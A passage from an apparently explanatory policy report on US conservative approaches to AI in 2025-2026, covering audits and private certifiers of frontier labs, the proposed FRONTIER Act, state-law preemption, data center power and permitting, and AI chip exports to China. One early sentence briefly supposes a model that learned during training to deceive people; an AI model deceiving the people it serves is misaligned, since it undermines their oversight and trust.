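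A spending threshold also exempts startups, an advantage for conservatives who worry about regulatory capture. But it would miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model or copied an expensive one. The paper warned that automated research might greatly reduce the compute needed for training. That would make dangerous models cheaper to build, and a $1 billion threshold would miss more and more of the companies that could build them.

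Ball and Ramakrishnan were also skeptical of regulating how people use AI, the approach many free-market writers prefer. Their example was HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in important decisions about consumers. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a business might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Rules on use also come too late if a model has already learned during training to deceive people. This argument separates AGI-aware conservatives from those who see AI as an ordinary tool and want the law to deal only with misuse.

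### Disclosure without auditors

By early 2026, Ball had found a weakness in the transparency laws he had accepted. He asked readers of Hyperdimensional to imagine that the law required Walmart to publish its accounts but auditing did not exist. Walmart could report any income it liked, and investors could not check the figure. People trust corporate accounts because private firms audit them, using standards that another private body writes under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Auditing costs public companies on average less than 0.1 percent of their revenue, according to an estimate Ball made with OpenAI's Codex.

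The first dispute over SB 53 fit the analogy. Within a day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release in February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI safety group, alleged online that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own safety policy. Ball declined to say who was right, because he was advising an organization that was preparing a report on the law. He complained that the policy contained unavoidable ambiguities that no trusted institution could settle, so people argued about them on the internet.

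Ball's comparison understates what SB 53 already does, since California's attorney general can seek a fine from a company that lies. But the attorney general has to suspect a lie first, and an auditor who sees the company's records every year is more likely to find one. Early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required audits, but legislators removed those provisions. Ball thought this was probably for the better because the provisions did not settle who could be an auditor or who would check the auditors' work.

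Ball now proposed private bodies that would start by verifying whether labs keep their public promises, which would not require a new law. Insurers could make passing verification a condition of coverage. Ball disclosed that he owned a small stake in an AI insurance startup and was affiliated with Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification.

### Objections to private certifiers

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, gave Ball's original plan a friendly but critical reading. In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, he wrote that the plan had many appealing properties and deserved serious consideration, partly because it might be politically viable at the time. The two debated the details in comments on a public copy of Ball's post but reached no conclusion. Brundage later founded an institute to develop independent audits of AI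 companies, and Ball became an unpaid adviser to it.

The most familiar danger is that certifiers will compete to be lenient, since the labs they judge are also their customers. Auditors have the same conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001, and Congress responded by creating a new board to oversee auditors. Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage bonds while taking payment from the bonds' issuers.

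Ball's main answer was that every lab would lose its protection if its certifier lost its license. He also suggested limiting how many of a certifier's staff could come from the industry and requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies. But the threat of revocation works only if the commission is willing to carry it out. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that the US had between five and ten frontier developers. If there were six, and three certifiers each oversaw two, revoking one license would expose a third of the industry to lawsuits at once. Officials who believe the country is racing China to AGI would be especially reluctant to do that. The commission would be more credible if it could also fine certifiers.

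Others may object that the plan gives labs protection from lawsuits in return for too little. In the hospital example, suppose the lab thinks it has a 5 percent chance each year of losing a $200 million suit, so the safe harbor is worth $10 million a year to it. The lab would pay $3 million for a certificate even if the audits made nobody safer. The public gains only if certification prevents more harm than the fear of lawsuits would have. Ball said that labs could compare the two systems and choose, in "a kind of market test", but the hospitals do not get to choose.

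This objection should especially trouble laissez-faire conservatives, because the plan gives up the lawsuits they usually prefer to regulation. Ball replied that courts compensate victims poorly. Only about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85 percent under the federal vaccine injury compensation program. But his plan included no such compensation fund. He was willing to weaken the safe harbor, for example by limiting it to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage. For larger incidents, courts could presume that a certified lab had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise.

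The case for auditing AI labs before harm occurs is strongest for the disasters that worry people who expect AGI. No lab could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than the size of the harm would justify. This is a reason for audits, but not for exempting labs from liability for damage they could pay for.

Ball acknowledged that certification could also keep new companies out of the market. Audit fees of 0.1 percent of revenue would come to $10 million for a lab with sales of $10 billion, enough to buy a great deal of expert testing. A startup with sales of $20 million would pay $20,000, too little for a serious audit of a frontier model. Ball's plan would let the startup decline certification, but it would then compete against larger companies protected from lawsuits by people their customers had harmed. He hoped that AI would make audits cheap and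 that some certifiers would specialize in startups or open-source developers. Lawmakers could more simply exempt companies below a certain size.

### Illinois and the Great American AI Act

Legislators restored the audits in 2026 with Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to have independent third parties audit their safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. He said that Congress and the president should pass something similar but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether that framework is adequate.

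On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill meant to close that gap. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described its main provisions. The 269-page draft would have given CAISI a formal legal basis and a budget of $100 million a year. Frontier developers would have had to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by CAISI to check their safety claims. These verifiers would also have judged whether a company's safeguards were adequate and recommended changes if they were not. In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

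Few people liked the trade. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical. Several AI safety groups opposed the draft. Parts of industry and organized labor also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

On July 23, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a compute threshold with the kind of company-based trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. It applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations and has two tiers:

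- Large developers have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do.
- Very large developers have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Licensed verifiers would also assess whether their safeguards are good enough.

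A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers. A verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This rule is fairer to verifiers than Ball's version, and it gives them a strong reason to put their doubts in writing.

Unlike Ball's plan, the bill makes audits compulsory. It also sets one public standard for adequate safeguards: a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody knows how to measure this. A verifier would have to compare, say, faster drug research with a very small chance of an engineered pandemic, and two competent verifiers could disagree by a factor of a thousand about that chance. The Commerce Department would write rules on when a developer must correct a deficiency.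 Because those rules could require a correction before anyone was hurt, this part of the bill is precautionary, though private experts would do most of the judging.

A separate section would let the secretary of commerce restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a fast hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), companies that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and no other federal power could be used to restrict a model on those grounds. This limit might appeal to conservatives who fear arbitrary government. LawAI, a legal research institute, had criticized an earlier federal intervention for relying on improvised powers and giving the affected company no due process.

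Fathom praised the bill for licensing competing verifiers rather than writing one testing method into law. The speaker referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and the House has not voted on it. The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### The fight over preemption

Techno-optimists wanted to preempt state AI laws well before there was a federal law to replace them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then tried to preempt state laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband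 money.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but that usually takes an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorized an agency to make. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this argument at each stage. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. By late November, neither the commission's theory nor the task force had produced a court ruling on whether state AI laws must give way.

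The pressure may have had some effect anyway. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI used in important decisions. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

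Preemption divides conservatives because they want companies to face few rules but also want states to govern themselves. Byron Donalds, a leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida and otherwise an ally of Trump's, said he disagreed with the president about it. The case for a single national rule is stronger for frontier models than for most products, because a lab trains one model for the whole country and the theft of that model would be a national loss. Ball wanted federal agencies rather than states to oversee private verifiers for a similar reason. But this is an argument for replacing state rules with a federal one. Removing them without a replacement would leave the country relying on the labs' word, a situation Ball criticized in his essay on audits.

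The FRONTIER Act as introduced would replace them. States could not impose new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports concerning catastrophic risks, but they could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate people who use AI. In November, after the midterm elections gave Democrats control of the next House, Trahan published a revised outline with what she called "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does.

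That would take away much of what industry wanted from a national standard, because any state could add to it. Courts would also have the difficult task of deciding, for each duty, which law protects people more, since Illinois requires audits and New York gives companies less time than California does to report most incidents.

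## Federal support for energy and data centers, 2025 to 2026

Training a frontier model requires a data center and electricity to run it, and state and local officials decide most questions about land use, power lines and household electricity rates. A conservative who opposes federal regulation of AI labs may still want the federal government to remove obstacles to these projects, or even help pay for them.

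### Why power is scarce

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November 2026, and that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, could draw 946 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data center estimates leave out cooling, and Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. It projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

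AI still accounts for only about 2 percent of American electricity use, and all data centers for 5 percent, according to Our World in Data. The problem is how fast that use is growing. The Electric Power Research Institute estimated in February that data centers could use 9 to 17 percent of the country's power by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*). Ostrovsky (2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*) calculated that American AI data centers could demand 100 gigawatts (GW) by then if recent trends continue. All of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

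Supply grows much more slowly. The median power project took four years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially in Texas, five years in New York, and more than six and a half in California, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Speed Grid Connection Using ‘Smart AI Fast Lanes’ and Competitive Prizes*. Environmental review can add to the wait. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit, which agencies can extend.

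Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. xAI, now part of SpaceX, used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. For Colossus 2, it put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

China has less trouble with power than the United States. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) reported in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that Chinese builders routinely finish 100 MW facilities in under a year, and that the national grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030. But they put total data center capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 GW in the United States and just over 24 GW in China.

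The gap in AI computing is wider because China is short of good chips. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites. It has about 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its computing capacity, according to Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2, in Memphis, therefore gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. China's abundant electricity will become a greater advantage if its chips improve, so the argument from rivalry is mainly about the future.

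### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out its approach in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whose drafting Ball led. R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* noted that officials received more than 10,000 public comments while preparing the plan. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed it. They described AI as an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, and wrote that the US had to win a race for global dominance.

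The plan has three parts, or pillars:

- Innovation: agencies should remove rules that hinder AI, consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary money, support open models and use AI more themselves.
- Infrastructure: the country should build data centers, power plants and chip factories faster and train the electricians and technicians they need.
- Diplomacy and security: the US should sell AI to its allies, deny advanced chips to its adversaries, test frontier models for national security risks and guard against engineered diseases.

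America's AI Action Plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". But it also recommended that the Pentagon arrange priority access to private computing power in a national emergency, and that research institutions receiving federal money be required to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The plan combined a general presumption against regulation with exceptions for specific threats, as Ball's writing does.

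On infrastructure, America's AI Action Plan proposed faster permits, federal sites and a ban on equipment from foreign adversaries in data centers and the networks that serve them. It also proposed upgrading existing power lines, getting large customers to use less power when the grid is under strain, and connecting geothermal and nuclear plants quickly. Another proposal was to stop power plants from closing "prematurely", which can mean overruling an owner. The Energy Department had already done so in May 2025, when it ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open days before its owner planned to close it.

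### The permitting order

Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), on July 23, 2025, the day the plan came out. It defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI. A project qualifies for help if it meets any of four conditions:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 MW of electricity demand;
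- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Factories and infrastructure that supply data centers can also qualify. The order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, transmission lines, chips and network hardware, but doesn't mention wind or solar power. The fourth condition gives the secretaries wide discretion, so a smaller company may need to know the right official to qualify.

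Most of the order concerns environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, including many permits and loans. Trump told agencies to find and create more categorical exclusions, which exempt types of work that normally do little harm. He also told them to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. A developer building a $10 billion campus could borrow $4.9 billion from the government without the loan triggering a review, although a federal permit might still trigger one.

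Other provisions shorten or combine reviews. A federal council may post a project and its permit schedule on a public dashboard under a 2015 law known as FAST-41. Wildlife agencies are to assess ten years of common construction work together instead of project by project. The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit for building in wetlands and waterways. The Environmental Protection Agency was to revise its air, water and waste rules to speed construction, and to identify polluted industrial sites that developers could reuse.

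The order also directs the Interior and Energy departments to authorize data centers on suitable federal land, and allows the Pentagon to lease land on military bases through competitive bidding. The next day, the Energy Department chose four sites, at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In January 2025, President Biden had also ordered agencies to lease land for AI data centers, with conditions on clean energy, but Trump revoked that order.

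Finally, Trump told the Commerce Department to start an initiative offering loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are advance purchases like those in Operation Warp Speed. The order provided no new money for the initiative.

The order does less for an ordinary private project than its title implies. A data center on private land often needs no federal environmental study, but it still needs local zoning approval, state air permits and a utility willing to connect it. The order cannot provide any of these.

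### Removing rules and using the state

Conservatives who support data centers often ask for faster permits, federal loans, and federal power to override local officials all together, but laissez-faire principles support only faster permits, which let companies spend their own money sooner. Loans put taxpayers' money at risk, and federal overrides take decisions away from the people who live near the site.

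The Foundation for American Innovation has worked on both sides of this line. Thomas Hochman, its director of energy and infrastructure policy, has promoted permitting reform. He told Heatmap that the FREEDOM Act aimed to protect developers from abuse of the permitting process, a protection that key Senate Democrats had demanded because of Trump's campaign against offshore wind. The bill would restrain officials as well as speed construction.

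But Hochman also led the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter Supporting Baseload Tax Credits and Loans* (2025), which asked senators to keep tax credits for nuclear, geothermal, hydroelectric and storage projects, citing AI's demand for power. Two months earlier, he had signed the foundation's *Letter of Support for LPO* (2025), which defended the Energy Department's loan office. That letter credited the office with financing the only new nuclear reactors then under construction in the country and warned that staff cuts could slow nuclear power for AI data centers.

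The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants faster technological progress, proposed "Special Compute Zones" with public financing and faster permits for very large training sites. In return, developers would have to improve their security. This requirement is the most direct link between power policy and the fear of Chinese spies. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, part of a policy playbook that the foundation helped produce, recommended using federal land partly because local authorities have limited control there.

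A conservative energy group's C3 News Magazine published a stronger version, in which the Energy Department could overrule other authorities on siting and permits within the zones. Developers would win awards for reaching milestones, starting with at least 5 MW within six months. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, also wanted data centers on Energy Department land, but its argument was based on rivalry with China (FDD 2025). The idea is not limited to conservatives. Anthropic proposed leasing military and Energy Department land to avoid state and local zoning.

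Free-market groups most like the DATA Act, proposed by Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas. Foley Hoag's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* describes how the bill would create a new kind of company, the consumer-regulated electric utility. Such a utility could sell power to a data center and be exempt from the main federal electricity laws as long as it stayed physically separate from the grid. Fifteen conservative and libertarian groups endorsed the bill, according to Energy Central's *Coalition Letter in Support of Removing Federal Barriers to Off-Grid Power*.

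| Measure | Supporters | Removes rules | Uses state power or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster federal permits | Ball (in the Action Plan), Hochman | Yes | No |
| Off-grid utilities | Cotton, free-market groups | Yes | No |
| Data centers on federal land | Ball (in the Action Plan), FDD | Partly, by avoiding local zoning | Yes, public land |
| Special Compute Zones | IFP, the foundation | Yes | Yes, financing and security conditions |
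| Federal siting power | C3 News Magazine | For developers | Yes, it overrides local refusal |
| Loans and tax credits for power | Hochman | No | Yes |
| Equity stakes | The Trump administration | No | Yes |

### Loans and shares

The Department of Energy's loan office survived, and Congress gave it a new program in July 2025. The department's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026) put the office's available lending authority at more than $250 billion. The largest deal is a $26.5 billion package for Southern Company to build or upgrade more than 16 GW of power in Georgia and Alabama. The office is also lending up to $1.52 billion to reopen the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan and $1 billion to reopen the Crane plant in Pennsylvania. It has conditionally offered $17.5 billion to speed up ten large new reactors by funding parts that take a long time to make.

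The department said the Southern loans would save customers more than $7 billion. Part of that saving is a transfer from taxpayers, because the government can borrow more cheaply than a utility and taxpayers take on some of the risk that private lenders would charge for. If demand from data centers never arrives, customers or taxpayers may have to pay for unneeded plants.

In August 2025, the administration went further and bought about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that Congress had already funded, mostly under the CHIPS Act of 2022, so Trump could argue that taxpayers were getting shares for money they would otherwise have given away. But Intel was released from some of the conditions attached to the grants. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

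Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky suggested that partial government ownership of Intel was a step toward socialism. A more practical objection is that a government that owns part of Intel has a reason to use its tariffs, chip export licenses and computer purchases against Intel's competitors. Customers may also buy from Intel to please officials. Ball distinguishes equity for households from equity for the government, and giving equity in AI companies to households instead would avoid some of this danger. People who expect AGI have a reason to want advanced chip factories in America, but a government contract to buy chips would serve that purpose without making the government an owner.

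### Opposition and electricity prices

Data centers are unpopular. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey reported by the University of Florida, 21 percent of Americans supported building new ones in the country and 14 percent would support one in their own community. New York legislators passed a one-year moratorium that month, and Senator Sanders has sponsored a national one. Skeptics on the right want limits on construction, but Trump has posted that data centers produce "LIQUID GOLD", as Nicastro reported in The American Conservative.

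Everlyn and colleagues attribute China's speed partly to a lack of public protests. Satellite images of Horinger show that builders demolished villages for data centers. Conservatives who value property and local self-government would not want to copy that, and some of America's delay comes from protecting those things.

The main complaint is about electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents for each one. A data center then buys another 2 billion. If the utility has spare capacity, it can spread the same $1 billion over 12 billion kilowatt-hours, and the charge falls to 8.3 cents. But if it has to spend another $500 million a year to serve the data center and spreads that cost across all customers, the charge rises to 12.5 cents.

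Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower average retail power prices. Between 2020 and 2025, prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centers, often rose less than the national average. The National Taxpayers Union has used similar evidence to defend the data center industry.

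Wholesale prices in the power market that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. Average electricity bills in Pennsylvania rose 13 percent in a year, according to Phenomenal World (2026). Some analysts blame the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts for the wholesale increase. Texas, which relies less on forecasts and also has many new data centers, saw a much smaller increase. Prices from periods of spare capacity are a poor guide to what households will pay once that capacity runs out.

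### Who should pay

Levy (2026) reported in February that politicians of both parties had settled on making technology companies pay for their data centers' energy needs. Trump asked for a "ratepayer protection pledge". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to him, found no evidence that data centers were yet a major cause of higher household electricity rates, but wanted protections in place before they became one. It said large customers should build, bring or buy their own power and pay for the lines they need.

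States have more direct tools than a pledge. By December 2025, 34 states had adopted or were considering at least 65 special tariffs for large customers, according to Duke University. Duke also noted that nobody knew how to enforce the companies' voluntary promises. Texas requires large data centers to fund their grid connections and upgrades. *Texans Can Have Data Centers and Affordable Energy Too*, published in The Daily Signal, defends this policy. In the invented example above, charging the data center for the extra $500 million would protect everyone else from the increase.

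Having data centers pay the full cost of their power supply is easy to reconcile with free markets, because they get no subsidy. A rule that forces them off the grid is harder to defend. Americans for Prosperity's *President Trump is Right* supports letting companies build power plants beside their data centers, but the Washington Examiner's *Powering AI data centers with free market reforms* opposes requiring it, because the government would be singling out one industry. Off-grid sites also pay nothing toward the grid's fixed costs, so households lose the chance of lower rates. They can also worsen local pollution. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's first Colossus site after the company installed gas turbines.

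Flexible electricity use might help more than either. Data centers could free up 76 GW on the existing grid by partly shutting down when demand peaks, according to an estimate Ostrovsky cites. This would cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power. Companies have so far found these partial shutdowns technically difficult.

Reason's *The Best Way To Keep Data Centers From Driving Up Electricity Costs* (2026) opposes moratoriums on data centers because they would reduce jobs and local revenue. But libertarians who want to prevent state bans must decide who should have the power to block them. Federal siting power would protect a landowner's right to build by weakening the states' authority, and a later administration could use the same power for projects that conservatives dislike.

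### How much of this depends on AGI

Most of the deregulation would make sense without any expectation of AGI. Conservatives have long wanted faster permits for pipelines, mines and factories, and Hochman's letter on tax credits cited manufacturing as well as AI. The Action Plan's infrastructure section never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Elsewhere, the plan identifies slow adoption by large organizations as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI, a description that fits an important but fairly ordinary technology.

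AI companies seem to need permission more than money. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion. Electricity to run it at full power, including cooling, would cost about $700 million a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 2 percent of that. If the equipment becomes obsolete in five years, leaving it idle for six months wastes about $3.6 billion, so its owner would pay double for electricity to avoid the delay. Cheap federal loans therefore give AI companies little extra reason to build, though they may keep household bills down and help utilities finance slow projects such as nuclear plants.

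Those projects also fit poorly with the shortest forecasts. The administration wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030, so most would start producing power well after that. They would come too late to help if AGI arrived in 2028, but they could matter on Ball's forecast of superintelligence in five to ten years or a little longer. They would also be useful if AI grew slowly and factories needed the power instead. Short forecasts are a better argument for gas turbines, reopened plants and flexible power use. Anthropic, which expects powerful AI soon, asked for 50 GW of additional power for the industry by 2027, according to Just Security.

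Expecting AGI matters most to the case for overriding local refusals and for publicly financing very large, secure training sites. A county that turns down a data center avoids the noise and the strain on its grid, while the rest of the country loses some computing power. If AI is an ordinary technology, the developer can build in another county and little is lost. If a year's delay could make the country lose a decisive lead, that might justify providing federal land or even using federal power over siting. But the US already has far more AI computing power than China, and developers can spread a training run over several sites, so one county's refusal is unlikely to have that effect.

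## The dispute over selling AI chips to China, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, the US government has restricted which American AI chips Chinese companies may buy, adding to China's shortage of good ones. Conservatives who want the US to beat China disagree about whether these restrictions help.

### How a chip export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government license before sending a listed item or technology abroad. For AI chips, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system:

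1. It sets a performance threshold. A company may ship a chip below it to most Chinese customers without asking.
2. A company that wants to ship a chip above the threshold applies for a license, naming the buyer and the intended use.
3. Officials start from a presumption. Under a presumption of denial they refuse unless the applicant has an unusually good case, and under a presumption of approval they agree unless they find a problem. Case-by-case review has no default.
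4. Investigators look for smugglers and for buyers who pass chips on to someone else. Violators can face fines, prison or the loss of export rights.

The main threshold uses a score called total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about the same either way. Since October 2023, sellers have needed a license to export data center chips that score 4,800 or more to China.

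| Chip | Trillion operations × bits | Score | Compared with 4,800 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 0.5 times | 4.0 terabytes a second |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 3.3 times | 4.8 terabytes a second |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 × 16 | 20,912 | 4.4 times | 6.0 terabytes a second |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | 7.5 times | 8.0 terabytes a second |

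The 2023 rules also have a lower category, which covers chips that score at least 2,400 and have a high enough performance per square millimeter. The H20's score is 32 points below that threshold. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and deliberately kept it below the limits, as Khawam (2026) explained in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*.

The processing score reflects little about a chip's memory. A chip running a finished model spends much of its time reading the model's weights, so memory bandwidth often limits how fast it can generate text. The H20 has 15 percent of the H200's processing score but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth. This makes it poor for training a frontier model but rather good for running a finished one, a difference that a threshold based on processing alone does not capture.

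### From the 2022 rules to the H200

The Biden administration restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China in August 2022 and published general rules that October. The rules initially covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992, so the company reduced the chip's data transfer rate to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its processing performance the same, and sold it in China as the A800. Officials dropped the transfer-rate test in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

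Chinese companies could also get chips through other countries, so in its last week the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended license requirements to most of the world. Eighteen close allies faced few limits. About 120 other countries, including Israel and Poland, got national caps of very roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, though companies that met security conditions could exceed them. China stayed under a near-total ban. The rule also placed the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control, an idea that officials returned to in 2026.

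Nvidia and Sacks argued that the caps would drive friendly countries to Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the diffusion rule. A conservative could welcome the repeal and still want strict limits on China, because the rule mostly restrained sales to countries that were not rivals.

Trump's policy toward China changed direction twice. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In July the administration allowed the sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. That month, America's AI Action Plan called for denying advanced computing power to adversaries and exploring ways to check where chips are.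 The administration regarded the H20 as old technology, so it did not treat the plan and the sales as contradictory.

That defense was harder to make for the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's processing score. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). He had discussed chip purchases with Xi Jinping, China's leader, at an October summit. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a processing score below 21,000 and less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are within those limits, but Blackwell chips are not.

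The government collects its share as a tariff on chips that enter the US on their way to China. Critics have questioned whether this is legal, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. At an assumed price of $30,000, each H200 sold brings the Treasury $7,500. The officials who decide whether a sale endangers the country now raise money for the government each time they approve one, which ought to bother anyone who distrusts regulators.

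The January rule also requires exporters to certify that their Chinese customers have procedures to keep the chips from the military, and it caps shipments of each chip to China at half of that chip's American sales. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, doubted that anyone could verify the certifications, because a buyer can move chips once they are in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations went further and called for a ban on all AI chip exports to China, Khawam reported.

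### Dependence or denial

Sacks held that the US is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips than if China learns to do without them. Chinese engineers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it hard to switch to another company's chips. Each sale Nvidia wins also takes from Huawei money it could use to design its next chip. And a country that depends on American chips has to worry that Washington will cut it off.

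Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes the same argument with more emphasis on business. He complained in 2025 that a $50 billion market was closed to American companies, and said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition "only strengthens them abroad" (Associated Press, *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, 2026). This is a recognizably free-market position, in which the decision to sell rests mostly with the seller and competition is expected to achieve more than a ban.

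The hawks argue that China has engineers, electricity and data but lacks advanced chips. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called this lack the "central bottleneck" that keeps China from overtaking the US in AI. The bottleneck matters more to people who expect AGI, because once a model can do an AI researcher's job, the number of chips determines how many such researchers a country can run at once. Selling chips to a rival is then close to supplying it with researchers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

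Much of the disagreement is about timing. Suppose, hypothetically, that selling chips would double China's AI computing power for the next three years and delay Huawei from catching up until 2036 instead of 2032. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 would oppose the sales, because China would gain computing power before AGI, when it mattered most, and Huawei would be delayed only afterward. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy over decades might support them, since market share in the 2030s would matter more than a temporary lead. Sacks wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had proved wrong, so his chip policy is at least consistent with his forecast.

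### What the 2026 figures favor

The dependence theory holds only if American chips replace Chinese ones. That depends on whether Huawei and its Chinese competitors have chips they cannot sell.

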